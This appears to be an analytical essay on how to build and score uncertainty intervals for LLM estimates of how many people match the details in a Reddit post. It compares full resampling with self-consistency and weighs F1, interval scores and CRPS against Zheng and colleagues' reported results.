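| Number of questions | Width when all ends are multiplied | Width if the errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| 2 | 1.8 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 4 | 3.6 bits | 1.7 bits |
| 8 | 7.1 bits | 2.4 bits |

The first width grows in proportion to the number of questions, and the second (computed here on a log scale) in proportion to its square root. Texts in the test set have 3.87 details on average, so the reported width of 3.8 bits is about what we would expect from the middle column. If that column does describe these intervals, they would have been roughly half as wide with independent errors.

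One reason to keep the extra width is that a model might underestimate every unusual trait, which would make all the answers wrong in the same direction. But the formula can't estimate the size of a consistent bias, because that bias doesn't show up in the spread of repeated answers. The extra width may also make up for some of the missing variation between structures, but only by luck, because it grows with the number of questions even when there was no doubt about which questions to ask. A post with eight obvious details therefore gets a much wider interval than a post with two details and one crucial ambiguity.

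### What it saves

By the earlier count, a post with five details takes 17 model calls per run, so five full runs take 85. Self-consistency needs one full run plus four more answers to each of the five questions, or 17 + 20 = 37 calls. In general, with m details and n answers to each question, full resampling takes n(2 + 3m) calls and self-consistency takes 2 + 2m + nm.

This count leaves out three optional checks in the prompts that Zheng and colleagues publish. Two check whether to split a question into simpler ones, and the third checks whether an answer looks roughly correct. If each check takes one call per detail, a run needs 32 calls, five full runs need 160, and self-consistency needs 52 if only the answers are repeated. The repeated calls also probably take less compute than most, since their prompts leave out the post.

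By the simpler count, self-consistency could collect 14 answers to every question with the compute used for five full runs. That would give a much better estimate of the spread of the answers but no new information about the structure. If the first pass missed the link between autism and social anxiety, all 14 answers would be around 10%.

A better use of the money might be to run the whole pipeline five times and ask each question twice within every run, which takes 110 calls, 25 more than ordinary full resampling. We could then estimate the first term in the law of total variance from the difference between the two answers to the same question, and the second from the remaining differences between runs. With only five structures, the second estimate would be rough for any one post, but its average over many posts would show how much variation self-consistency leaves out. Dustin and Clarke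 also show that the law can be applied again to its first term. With repeats at more than one step, the same approach could separate the variation due to the choice of details from the variation due to the choice of dependencies.

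## How are intervals scored, and what does each score reward?

Full resampling tends to give wide intervals and self-consistency narrow ones. To compare them, we need a score that weighs an interval's width against its chance of containing the true value. Zheng and colleagues used precision, recall and F1, which researchers normally use to grade search engines and classifiers. Statisticians usually prefer the interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972. The two approaches can rank the same intervals in opposite orders.

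### Precision, recall and F1

For each post, annotators worked out k at least twice, taking the details in different orders, and often got different answers. The gold interval runs from the lowest of these values to the highest. Zheng and colleagues treat it and the predicted interval as sets of whole numbers and count the overlap, meaning the numbers that belong to both:

precision = overlap ÷ size of the predicted interval

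recall = overlap ÷ size of the gold interval

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Size here means how many whole numbers an interval contains. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives a simpler version:

F1 = 2 × overlap ÷ (size of the predicted interval + size of the gold interval)

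Take the two intervals from the earlier examples. Five full runs gave an interval whose exact upper end was 6,593.7, so it contains the whole numbers from 1 to 6,593. Repeated answers to two questions gave 464 to 1,736. Suppose, to keep things simple, that the two methods returned these same intervals on three different texts:

| Text | Gold interval | Precision, recall and F1 of 1 to 6,593 | Precision, recall and F1 of 464 to 1,736 |
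|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400 to 900 | 8%, 100%, 14% | 34%, 87%, 49% |
| Second | 3,000 to 4,000 | 15%, 100%, 26% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Third | 3,000 to 4,000 | 15%, 100%, 26% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Average | | 13%, 100%, 22% | 11%, 29%, 16% |

On the first text, the narrow interval shares the 437 numbers from 464 to 900 with the gold interval, so its F1 is 2 × 437 ÷ (1,273 + 501), or 49%. The wide interval scores only 14%. But the narrow interval scores zero on the other two texts, and the wide one scores higher overall.

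The averages in the last row, 22% and 16%, are Macro-F1 scores, which means that F1 is calculated for each text and then averaged, so every text has equal weight. Otherwise, a single text with a gold interval millions of people wide would outweigh all the others.

Macro-F1 can be far below both average precision and average recall. Suppose the predicted interval for one text covers 1% of the gold interval and nothing outside it, so precision is 100% and recall is 1%. For a second text, the predicted interval contains the whole gold interval but is 100 times as wide, so precision is 1% and recall is 100%. Average precision and average recall are both 50.5%, but F1 is about 2% on each text, so Macro-F1 is also about 2%.

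### When does it pay to widen an interval?

Suppose that an interval either contains the whole gold interval or misses it completely, and that it is c times as large. When it hits, its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/c, so F1 is 2/(c + 1). When it misses, F1 is zero. If it hits on a share h of the texts, then

Macro-F1 = 2h ÷ (c + 1).

An interval the same size as the gold interval has c = 1, so its Macro-F1 equals its hit rate. Making the interval c times as large raises the score only if the hit rate rises by a factor of more than (c + 1)/2. To score higher, an interval three times the gold size has to hit more than twice as often, and one nine times the gold size has to hit more than five times as often.

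Because the hit rate can't exceed 100%, widening intervals can raise the score only up to a limit. A method that hits 20% of the time at the gold size can gain from widening only up to nine times that size. If it hits 5% of the time, the limit is 39 times. Macro-F1 can therefore reward wider intervals when the model's estimates are poorer. This is reasonable up to a point, since poorer estimates should come with more uncertainty.

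The rule ignores partial overlaps, which earn some credit, and it assumes that c is the same for every text.

### What changes when there is a single true number

Many questions have one true answer instead of a gold range. The gold interval then has size 1, recall on each question is either 0 or 1, and average recall is the same thing as coverage. With w whole numbers in the interval, precision on a hit is 1/w, and F1 is

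2 ÷ (w + 1) on a hit, and 0 on a miss.

Suppose the three texts have true values of 600, 3,500 and 3,500, all inside the old gold intervals. The wide interval contains all three values and has a Macro-F1 of 0.03%, while the narrow one contains only the first but has a Macro-F1 of 0.05%. The ranking has reversed, although the predictions are the same. The wide interval contains the true value three times as often, but it scores lower because it is 5.2 times as large. Its extra size mattered less against a gold interval because the formula adds the gold interval's size to both denominators. With a gold interval of 501 numbers, for example, the denominators are 7,094 and 1,774, a ratio of only 4.0.

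A Macro-F1 measured against gold intervals depends partly on how much the annotators disagreed, because an interval gets 100% only if it matches their range exactly. For the first text, a model that correctly answered "600" would have perfect precision but a recall of 1/501, so its F1 would be 0.4%, while the interval from 1 to 6,593 gets 14%.

Recall against a gold interval can still be read as coverage if we assume that the true k is equally likely to be anywhere in that interval. Under this assumption, a recall of 87% means an 87% chance that the predicted interval contains k. But the true k might lie outside the gold interval, since annotators make errors.

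### F1 has no target coverage

F1 has no setting for a stated level such as 90%, and the coverage that maximises it depends on the question.

Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about k follow a bell curve centred on 5,000, and we score her interval against the single true number. If the standard deviation is 3 people, the interval with the highest expected F1 contains five numbers and has about a 60% chance of containing k. If the standard deviation is 300, the best interval contains about 102 numbers and has only a 13.5% chance, so a forecaster who wanted a high F1 would report a range that she expected to be wrong about six times out of seven. The chance falls even though the curve has the same shape, because the F1 of an interval that contains k, 2/(w + 1), is almost inversely proportional to w when w is large. Expected F1 then depends mostly on the average probability per number in the interval,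 which is highest near the middle of the curve.

With gold intervals, the best coverage depends on how large the forecaster's uncertainty is compared with the annotators' disagreement.

F1 also does not measure how far an interval misses by. On the second text, the interval from 464 to 1,736 misses the gold interval by a factor of less than two, but it scores zero, just as an interval from 1 to 2 would.

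### A lower end of 1 costs almost nothing

For privacy, the most serious weakness of precision is that it is measured in numbers of people, and there are few whole numbers near the bottom of the scale. Suppose the gold interval is 400 to 900 and the prediction is 1 to 900. The prediction adds only 399 numbers, so its precision is 501/900, or 56%. A prediction of 400 to 1,299 also contains 900 numbers and has the same precision.

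These mistakes differ greatly for the writer. The second range overstates the number of people who fit her description by a few hundred at most, while the first includes the possibility that she is the only one.

Measuring lengths in bits gives the two intervals different precision. The gold interval is log₂(900/400) = 1.17 bits wide, and the interval from 1 to 900 is 9.81 bits wide, so its precision falls to 12%. The precision of the interval from 400 to 1,299 is 69%. On the three texts with gold intervals, Macro-F1 computed in bits is 10% for the wide interval and 21% for the narrow one, whereas the wide interval scores higher when lengths are measured in whole numbers.

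In a log version of F1, a gold interval with a single value would have a length of zero bits, so every prediction for that text would score zero. Counting each whole number k as the interval from k to k + 1 would fix this, but F1 would still have no target coverage.

### The interval score

The interval score starts from a stated level, such as 95%. Let α be the chance of a miss that the level allows, so α is 0.05 for a 95% interval. *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) gives the score in a compact form:

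score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the interval misses the truth

The distance is zero if the interval contains the truth. Lower scores are better. The multiplier 2/α is 4 for a 50% interval, 20 for a 90% interval, 40 for a 95% interval and 200 for a 99% interval, so the penalty for a miss grows with the confidence the forecaster claims.

The multiplier is chosen so that forecasters get the lowest expected score by reporting the interval they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster raises the upper end of a 90% interval by a tiny amount d. The extra width always adds d to the score. If the truth lies above the interval, the miss also shrinks by d, which lowers the score by 20d. The average reduction is 20d × P(truth lies above), which exceeds d when that probability is more than 5%. The forecaster should therefore keep raising the upper end until the probability falls to 5%. The same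 reasoning applies to the lower end, so in general each end belongs where the chance of a miss on that side is α/2.

These two points are quantiles of the forecaster's beliefs, and the interval between them is called equal-tailed because it leaves the same probability below it as above it. Statisticians call a score proper if forecasters get their best expected result by reporting what they believe. The interval score is proper for equal-tailed intervals, but F1 is not.

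Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, describe a family of scores that reward reporting these quantiles. They prove that the interval score is essentially the only one that treats the two ends symmetrically and doesn't change when we add the same constant to the interval and the true value.

Brehmer and Gneiting also ask whether a score could instead reward the shortest interval with the required coverage. The two kinds of interval can differ a lot for a skewed quantity. If smaller values are always more likely than larger ones, the shortest interval starts at the bottom of the scale, while the equal-tailed interval starts above it. They prove that no proper score for the shortest interval exists for several broad classes of distribution, but leave open some cases, such as mixtures of normal distributions. The equal-tailed interval suits k better, because an interval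 that always started at 1 would be useless as a warning. It also stays equal-tailed when the scale changes. For example, taking the logs of the ends of a 90% interval for k gives a 90% interval for log k that is also equal-tailed, whereas the same step generally doesn't turn the shortest interval for k into the shortest for log k.

A hit-or-miss score does suit intervals whose length is fixed in advance. Counting hits then rewards placing the interval where it is most likely to contain the truth, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that this is essentially the only score that does. F1 against a single true number works the same way once w is fixed. It can therefore be used to compare the positions of two equally large intervals, but it is not a sound way to decide how large they should be.

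### The same score in bits

When interval scores are measured in people, large populations can dominate the average. If a 95% interval misses a true population of 50 million by 10%, the penalty is 40 × 5 million, or 200 million people, and no result on a small town could offset it. Qin and Andriushchenko's forecasts range from fractions to hundreds of thousands and more, so they take logs of both endpoints and the true value before computing the interval score. They call the average the Mean Log Interval Score.

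The log version is still proper because taking logs preserves order, so each quantile of the logged values is the log of the original quantile. It belongs to the family that Brehmer and Gneiting describe, which allows any increasing transformation. Unlike the original score, it can change when the same constant is added to the interval and the truth, but it stays the same when both are multiplied by the same positive number.

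The base of the logarithm affects only the units. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) uses powers of ten and applies the interval score to the exponents. Its questions ask for orders of magnitude, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania, where the reference answer is 10¹³. If a model answers that question with a range from 10⁹ to 10¹¹, the width is 2 and the range misses the reference answer by 2. The score is 2 + 20 × 2 = 42 at the 90% level and 2 + 200 × 2 = 402 at the 99% level. Scores at different levels are therefore not comparable, and at high levels a few bad misses can dominate the average.

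The true values for the three texts are 600, 3,500 and 3,500. The wide interval contains all of them, so its score at every level is its width, 12.7 bits. The narrow interval is 1.9 bits wide and misses 3,500 by log₂(3,500/1,736), or about 1.01 bits. At 95%, each miss adds 40 × 1.01 = 40.5 bits, and the narrow interval's average score over the three texts is 28.9 bits. At 50%, each miss adds about 4 bits, and the average is 4.6 bits.

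The wide interval therefore scores much better than the narrow one if both are meant as 95% intervals, and much worse if both are meant as 50% intervals. They tie at a level of about 87.5%. Zheng and colleagues don't state a level for their intervals. Their formulas use two standard deviations, which suggests 95%, but their F1 comparison doesn't depend on that.

Adding the interval from 74 to 11,900, which came from applying the two-standard-deviation rule to the logs of the same five full runs, makes the disagreement between the scores clearer:

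| Interval | Macro-F1 on whole numbers | Macro-F1 in bits | Interval score in bits at 50% | Interval score in bits at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6,593 | 22% | 10% | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 74 to 11,900 | 13% | 16% | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 464 to 1,736 | 16% | 21% | 4.6 | 28.9 |

Macro-F1 on whole numbers ranks the interval from 74 to 11,900 last, because it contains almost twice as many numbers as the interval from 1 to 6,593. The log interval score at 95% ranks it first, because both intervals contain all three true values but the one from 74 to 11,900 is more than five bits narrower on a log scale. We can't tell from three invented texts which method is better, but they show that the choice of score can determine which method ranks first.

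### Giving the two ends different weights

The interval score is the sum of two parts, one for each end of the interval. The lower end's part is its distance from the truth, multiplied by (2/α − 1) if the truth lies below the interval. The upper end's part is its distance from the truth, multiplied by the same factor if the truth lies above the interval.

For the interval from 1 to 6,593, the lower end accounts for 10.9 of the 12.7 bits on average, and the upper end for 1.8. The score therefore shows which end of the interval causes most of the problem, as well as how large the problem is.

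Brehmer and Gneiting's family allows separate weights for the lower and upper parts of the score. Any positive weights leave the score proper, because they don't change which ends are best to report. Separate weights could help in a privacy tool, where a lower end that is too high gives false reassurance but an upper end that is too low is mostly harmless. Multiplying the lower part by ten would make the comparison depend mainly on the lower end, without encouraging anyone to report a lower end they don't believe.

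### Small counts

Scores give odd results when the answer must be one of a few whole numbers. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, the task is to give an 80% interval for a number that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. The multiplier is 2/0.2 = 10.

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
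| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All four are valid equal-tailed intervals with the same expected score, so the interval score does not favor either 80% or 100% coverage. A perfect forecaster could therefore have coverage well above the stated level, and a statistical test for exactly 80% coverage would eventually reject her forecasts. Brehmer and Gneiting conclude that comparing average scores is safer than testing coverage in such cases. This problem affects privacy estimates for the posts at greatest risk, where k is only a few people.

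### CRPS scores a whole distribution

An interval reports only two points of a forecaster's beliefs. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, judges the whole distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that the forecast gives to the truth being x or less, and let y be the truth. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 0 for x below the truth and 1 from the truth upwards. A perfect forecast would jump from 0 to 1 exactly at y, and CRPS adds up the squared gap between that jump and the forecast. Lower is better.

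For repeated runs of a model, another form is easier to compute:

CRPS = average |X − y| − ½ × average |X − X′|

Here X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures how far the draws are from the truth. The second rewards spread, so an unsure forecaster has no reason to overstate their certainty. A single-number forecast has no spread, so its CRPS is the absolute error.

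Suppose the forecast puts a fifth of the probability on each of the five full runs (200, 500, 800, 1,500 and 6,000), and we measure distance in bits. If the true k is 3,500, the average distance from the truth is 2.21 bits. Subtracting the credit for spread, 0.91, gives a CRPS of 1.30, compared with 2.13 for reporting only the median, 800. If the true k is 600, CRPS is 0.47 for the five runs and 0.42 for the median alone, because the spread was unnecessary. Over the three texts, CRPS averages 1.02 bits for the five runs and 1.56 for the median.

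CRPS is the interval score multiplied by α/2 and added up over all levels from 0% to 100%. The α/2 cancels the interval score's 2/α multiplier on misses, so at every level a miss adds only its distance from the interval. CRPS therefore puts much less weight on rare, large misses than the interval score does at 95% or 99%. The interval score at a high level is better suited to someone who mainly fears such misses.

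In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) try to predict the quality score that a language model's long answer will receive, with a 95% interval around each prediction. They use CRPS as their main score for these intervals. CRPS suits methods that produce a full distribution, as their regression models do. But an interval alone doesn't determine how probability is spread inside or outside it, so applying CRPS to one requires assuming a shape for the distribution.

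### Why coverage and average width can mislead together

Many papers report coverage and average width instead of F1 or a proper score. Readers usually discard any method whose coverage is wrong, then choose the remaining method with the smallest average width. *Forecast Evaluation of Quantiles, Prediction Intervals, and other Set-Valued Functionals* (2019) traces this practice to the older principle that forecasts should be as sharp as possible once they are calibrated.

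Coverage alone barely penalises intervals that are too wide. With a 95% target, the coverage of intervals that always contain the true value is off by only 5 percentage points, while that of intervals that never contain it is off by 95. Hsu and colleagues therefore treat the gap between actual and target coverage as a secondary measure.

Adding average width fixes that problem, but *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a worthless change to a method can reduce its average width without changing its coverage. (Conformal prediction is a family of techniques for adjusting intervals to reach a chosen coverage.) In the paper's example, two doctors, Alice and Bob, predict how long patients will take to recover. In past data, 60% of patients recovered within four years and 80% within five. Alice tells every patient "0 to 4 years".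 Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0 years".

Alice's intervals are 4 years wide and have 60% coverage. Bob tells a quarter of his patients, chosen at random, that they will recover at once, which gives those intervals zero width and zero coverage. His other intervals are 5 years wide and have 80% coverage, so his overall coverage is 0.75 × 80% = 60% and his average width is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years. By the usual reading, Bob is the better forecaster because his coverage equals Alice's and his intervals are narrower on average.

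Min and colleagues call the general construction the Prejudicial Trick, and it can be applied to any method. To reach 90% coverage, for example, it might return a single point 4% of the time and a 93.75% interval the other 96% of the time. Coverage is unchanged, since 0.96 × 93.75% = 90%. The average width falls whenever moving to the higher level increases width by a smaller proportion than it increases coverage. For Bob, coverage rises by a third, from 60% to 80%, while width rises by only a quarter, from four years to five.

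Min and colleagues tested the trick on ten real regression datasets at 90% coverage, and it reduced the average width on nine of them. The reductions were small, at most about 5%, and the researchers had added a bias to the data to imitate a badly fitted model. They also prove that the trick fails when the errors that set the interval's width follow a normal distribution. When a paper reports that a new method narrows intervals by 2% or 3%, readers can't tell from the coverage and width figures whether some of the gain comes from this kind of randomness, though these results don't show that published improvements are fake.

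Other measures of efficiency have the same weakness. When Min and colleagues applied the trick to a classification method, the method looked better on seven of ten alternative criteria.

The interval score rates Bob worse than Alice because it measures how far his absurd predictions miss, while coverage only counts them as misses. At the 60% level, α is 0.4 and the multiplier is 5. Suppose 60% of patients recover after 2 years, 20% after 4.5 years and 20% after 7 years. Alice's average miss is 0.7 years, so her score is 4 + 5 × 0.7 = 7.5. Bob's average miss is 1.175 years, because "0 to 0" misses by the patient's entire recovery time, so his score is 3.75 + 5 × 1.175 = 9.6. Bob does worse than Alice under any recovery times that fit the two percentages.

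*Beyond Conformal Predictors* also recommends proper scores such as this one when the data may change over time, since the coverage guarantees of conformal methods can then fail. Some of the methods it studies can return infinitely wide intervals, which would make the average score infinite. The paper therefore averages over the finite intervals only and reports the share of infinite ones separately. Without that share, readers could not tell whether a method had improved its average by returning infinite intervals for the hard questions.

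Min and colleagues propose a different safeguard, called interval stability. They run a method repeatedly on the same input with the same calibration data, compute the variance of the interval's width, and average that variance over inputs. A method with no randomness scores zero. With the trick added, the score was between about 0.6 and 1.3 on the ten datasets.

A high figure doesn't prove trickery, though, because a legitimate method that retrains one of its parts on every run had a higher figure than the trick on two of the ten datasets. Intervals built from a language model's repeated answers will also have a figure above zero, because five new runs will give a different mean and standard deviation. For these intervals, the measure is more useful for describing how much a writer's range would change if she ran the estimate again.

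## What did the direct comparison find, and why did the wider intervals score better?

Zheng and colleagues tested three kinds of interval on the 66 Reddit posts in their test set: full-resampling intervals from chains of thought, full-resampling intervals from BRANCH, and self-consistency intervals from BRANCH. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and took five samples per post. They compared each predicted interval with the annotators' gold interval for that post.

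| Method | Average size in bits | Macro-F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRANCH, self-consistency | 3.80 | 25.60% | 33.49% | 45.53% |
| BRANCH, full resampling | 11.00 | 32.03% | 34.49% | 74.89% |
| Chain of thought, full resampling | 12.70 | 24.11% | 25.78% | 83.02% |

Full resampling of BRANCH has the best Macro-F1, 6.4 points above self-consistency. Its recall is 29 points higher, but its precision is only one point higher.

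Wider intervals are not always more accurate, since the chain-of-thought intervals are wider still and score worst. They have the highest recall, at 83%, but their low precision brings down their score. Even 83% is well below the 95% that two standard deviations might suggest.

### Why Macro-F1 is lower than both precision and recall

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of individual posts, so it can be lower than both average precision and average recall, as it is in every row. Computing F1 from the average precision and recall instead gives 39.3% for chain of thought, 38.6% for self-consistency and 47.2% for full resampling of BRANCH. Full resampling still ranks first, but chain of thought now ranks above self-consistency.

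Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found that researchers use both formulas under the same name, although the results can differ by as much as 50 percentage points and can rank systems differently. Their note is about classifiers, where the average is over categories rather than posts, but the arithmetic is the same. According to *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (2024), the F1 of averages is harder to interpret because it multiplies precision and recall values from different categories. With intervals, it would give a method credit for high precision on one post and high recall on another, even if the method never had both on the same post. Averaging the F1 scores, as Zheng and colleagues did, is the better choice here.

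The two formulas give scores that differ by 13 to 15 points in the table, so with all three methods the predicted interval must be far larger than the gold interval on some posts, and much closer to it in size, or smaller, on others. On any post where the two intervals overlap, precision divided by recall equals the size of the gold interval divided by the size of the predicted one. If that ratio were the same on every such post, the two formulas would agree exactly, however many other posts scored zero.

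### Much wider in bits, but hardly wider in people

A difference of 7.2 bits means that the ratio between the upper and lower ends is about 150 times as large. The much wider intervals still have the same precision, probably because precision is based on a count of whole numbers, and most of the extra width is near the bottom of the scale, where there are few whole numbers.

Suppose that both BRANCH methods give a mean estimate of 680 people for a post with four details, and that repeated answers to each question have a standard deviation of 16% of their mean. The self-consistency interval is then about 146 to 2,064. For full resampling, the reported average ratio of standard deviation to mean, 1.013, gives an interval from 1 to 2,057. These intervals are 3.8 and 11.0 bits wide, matching the averages in the table. But their upper ends are almost the same, and the full-resampling interval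 contains only 7% more whole numbers (2,057 compared with 1,919).

If the gold interval is 400 to 900, self-consistency has a precision of 26% and an F1 of 41%, while full resampling has a precision of 24% and an F1 of 39%. Extending the lower end from 146 to 1 adds more than seven bits of width and lowers F1 by about two points.

I chose these inputs to match the averages, and real posts will vary a lot. The inputs still show that the "wider" intervals in this comparison needn't be much wider in the units that F1 uses.

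This reading assumes that the size in the table is log₂ of the ratio of the upper end to the lower end. Zheng and colleagues call it only the "log2 size", which could also mean log₂ of the count of whole numbers in the interval. The two are equal for an interval that starts at 1, but for the self-consistency interval above, the ratio gives 3.8 bits and the count gives 10.9 bits.

The ratio interpretation fits the rest of the table better. If 3.8 bits were a count, a typical self-consistency interval would contain about 14 whole numbers. For recall to be 46% on such a post, the gold interval could contain at most about 30. A full-resampling interval with 2,048 numbers would then have a precision below 2%, far below the table's 34%. Averages can hide a lot of variation between posts, so this calculation isn't conclusive, but the code that computed the column would settle the question.

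### How much does the lower end of 1 explain?

An interval that starts at 1 can miss the gold value only if its upper end is too low. How much this helps depends on how often the model's estimates are too high, which Zheng and colleagues report for single runs on all their test texts, including the chatbot conversations. The last column below, calculated from their figures, gives the share of texts on which an interval from 1 to five times the estimate would contain the gold value.

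| Method | k too low by more than a factor of five | k too high by more than a factor of five | Gold value between 1 and five times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRANCH, GPT-4o | 20.9% | 12.2% | 79.1% |
| Chain of thought, GPT-4o | 12.2% | 32.6% | 87.8% |
| Chain of thought, o3-mini | 16.5% | 24.3% | 83.5% |
| Chain of thought, o1-preview | 36.1% | 8.3% | 63.9% |

(The paper gives these as overestimates and underestimates of "privacy risk", a phrase it also uses for k itself. The table assumes that overestimating the risk means a k that is too low. This fits a comparison with Perplexity's sonar-deep-research, an AI search system, which usually gave a larger k than BRANCH and overestimated the risk less often.)

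For GPT-4o, the last column is close to the recall of the resampled intervals, which was 75% for BRANCH and 83% for chain of thought. So a rule that ignores the spread of the runs and multiplies one estimate by five would get about the same recall. We would expect the recall of the resampled intervals to be a little lower than the last column, since their upper end is typically about three times the mean, not five.

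Setting the lower end to 1 helps Macro-F1 much less. BRANCH's estimates were far too high on 12% of texts, by an average of 5.6 bits, or a factor of about 49. For example, if the mean estimate is 680 and the gold interval is 10 to 20, the interval from 1 to 2,057 has a recall of 100% but an F1 of only 1%.

In the example with a mean of 680, extending the lower end from 146 to 1 can add at most 13 points of F1 to any post, and only if the gold interval is almost exactly 1 to 145. About half of the posts would need gold intervals like that to produce the reported gain of 6.4 points. Average recall would then have risen by nearly 50 points, but it rose by 29. Extending the lower end can therefore explain most of the extra width and some of the extra recall, but probably not much of the gain in Macro-F1.

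More of that gain may come from posts where BRANCH's single pass makes k too low. In the social anxiety example, if the first pass missed the link with autism, the self-consistency interval was 160 to 240, which would score zero against a gold interval of 800 to 1,200. Full resampling gave an interval of 1 to 1,413 because some runs included the link, and this would score 44% against the same gold interval.

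But when the first pass includes the link, the self-consistency interval is 800 to 1,200, and its F1 is 100%. If that happens half the time, self-consistency averages 50% and beats full resampling. Varying the structure improves Macro-F1 only if the first pass gets the structure wrong often enough, or if the self-consistency interval fits poorly even when the structure is right. The results suggest that at least one of these was true of GPT-4o.

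### Why the chain-of-thought intervals scored worst

The two full-resampling methods are easier to compare, because both use the same formula and the same number of runs. The chain-of-thought intervals were 1.7 bits wider on average. If both kinds usually start at 1, the chain-of-thought intervals' upper ends are about three times as high as the others'.

This is probably because the estimates themselves are higher with a chain of thought. GPT-4o then overestimated k by more than a factor of five on 33% of texts, nearly three times as often as with BRANCH. Estimates from different chains also vary slightly more relative to their mean, but that difference would raise the upper end by only about 4%.

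High estimates help recall if the interval starts at 1, because it then contains nearly everything below its upper end. But they hurt precision, because each doubling of the upper end doubles the count of whole numbers in the interval. Zheng and colleagues correctly attribute the low Macro-F1 to the size of the intervals, but the extra size seems to come mainly from estimates that are too high rather than from greater uncertainty.

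### Do wide intervals win by avoiding zeros?

Wide intervals should score zero less often than narrow ones, because they are less likely to miss the gold interval completely. Average recall can't exceed the share of posts where the two intervals overlap. From the recall figures in the table, the chain-of-thought intervals missed completely on at most 11 of the 66 posts, those from full resampling of BRANCH on at most 16, and those from self-consistency on at most 35.

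These are only upper limits. If every miss were complete and every other post had a recall of 100%, the Macro-F1 scores would break down like this:

| Method | Share of posts with overlap | Average F1 on those posts |
|---|---|---|
| BRANCH, self-consistency | 46% | 56% |
| BRANCH, full resampling | 75% | 43% |
| Chain of thought, full resampling | 83% | 29% |

On this simplified account, switching BRANCH from self-consistency to full resampling increases the number of hits by 64% and reduces the score per hit by 24%, so the total score rises. Switching from BRANCH to chain of thought increases the number of hits by only 11% and reduces the score per hit by 32%, so the total score falls.

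So avoiding zeros can explain why full resampling of BRANCH beat self-consistency, and the same arithmetic explains why even wider intervals did worse. But the real posts must include some partial overlaps, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how many posts scored zero. The 66 individual scores would show how many did.

### Do the gold intervals favour full resampling?

The annotators' ranges come from different orders of the details leading them to different values of k. Full resampling also varies the order, while self-consistency doesn't. That alone might give full resampling a better score, even if the order has little to do with how uncertain k really is.

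The order of the details probably matters on some posts, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the gain. On average, the upper end of a self-consistency interval is already about 14 times the lower end. If two orders give estimates of 300 and 900, an interval that wide can easily contain both, provided it is in roughly the right place. The order should matter more on posts with one or two details, where self-consistency intervals tend to be much narrower, but those posts also have fewer possible orders.

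The error analysis also suggests a cause other than the order, since Zheng and colleagues traced none of BRANCH's wrong estimates to the order. But the order affects which questions the model has to ask, so it could have contributed to some of the errors they attributed to questions.

One test would be to fix the order, resample everything else and see how much of the gain remains. Another would be to sort the posts by the width of their gold intervals in bits. If the order is the main cause, full resampling should help most on posts where the annotators' values differ most.

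The gold intervals have a different problem, which affects all three methods. The accuracy figures for Reddit in the same paper are all multiples of 1/151, so the 66 posts probably have 151 gold values in total. Since each post has at least two, 47 or more would have exactly two. A third value calculated in the same way would fall between those two only about one time in three. Many gold intervals are therefore likely to be too narrow as ranges for the true k, and a prediction interval wide enough to reflect the uncertainty in k would lose precision.

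### What would a comparison at equal width show?

Zheng and colleagues report no comparison at equal width, so their results can't separate the benefit of resampling the structure from the benefit of wider intervals. A researcher could make this comparison without running the model again, by stretching every self-consistency interval by the same factor on a log scale until the average width reached 11.0 bits and then comparing recall. If full resampling still had higher recall, the disagreement between full runs would be informative about where k is, or at least about which posts need wide intervals.

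Stretching the interval from 146 to 2,064 in this way gives about 12 to 24,800. Full resampling gives an equally wide interval (11 bits), from 1 to 2,057, but almost all of it lies below the estimate. The stretched interval extends about equally far above and below the estimate, which should help because BRANCH's large errors are more often underestimates of k. These underestimates were 4.6 bits too low on average, and the stretched interval reaches 5.2 bits above the estimate, so it could easily have higher recall than full resampling.

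It would score only 4% on F1 against a gold interval of 400 to 900, because it contains twelve times as many whole numbers. Comparing intervals of equal width in people could therefore give a different answer from comparing intervals of equal width in bits, and the comparison in bits is more informative for k.

An even simpler baseline runs BRANCH once, then divides the estimate by five for the lower end of the interval and multiplies it by five for the upper end. Every interval is then log₂(25), or 4.6 bits, wide (ignoring the floor of 1). An interval contains the gold value when the estimate is within a factor of five of that value, which was true of 66.9% of estimates on Reddit posts.

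| Interval from BRANCH with GPT-4o | Pipeline runs | Width in bits | Share of gold values or gold interval contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | One, with estimates repeated | 3.8 | 46% |
| Divide and multiply by five | One | 4.6 | 67% |
| Full resampling | Five | 11.0 | 75% |

The simple interval is less than one bit wider than self-consistency and contains 21 percentage points more of the gold values. Full resampling adds another 8 points, but it needs five times as many runs and is 6.4 bits wider. The figures in the last column aren't strictly comparable, because the one for the simple interval counts individual gold values and the other two are average recalls, but that mismatch seems unlikely to explain a difference this large.

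The log interval score leads to the same conclusion. Across all the test texts, the reported errors imply that the simple interval would miss the gold value by 0.87 bits on average, counting hits as zero. At the 50% level, its score would be 4.6 + 4 × 0.87 = 8.1 bits. Full resampling can't score below its average width, which is 11.0 bits on the Reddit posts. At the 95% level, the simple interval would score about 39 bits, and full resampling might do better or worse, depending on how far its intervals miss the gold value.

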